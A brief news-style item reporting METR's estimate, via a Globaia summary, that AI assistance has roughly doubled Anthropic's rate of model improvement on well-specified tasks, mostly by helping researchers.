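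METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup, mainly by helping researchers rather than by working autonomously. If so, there is probably more work to review too.
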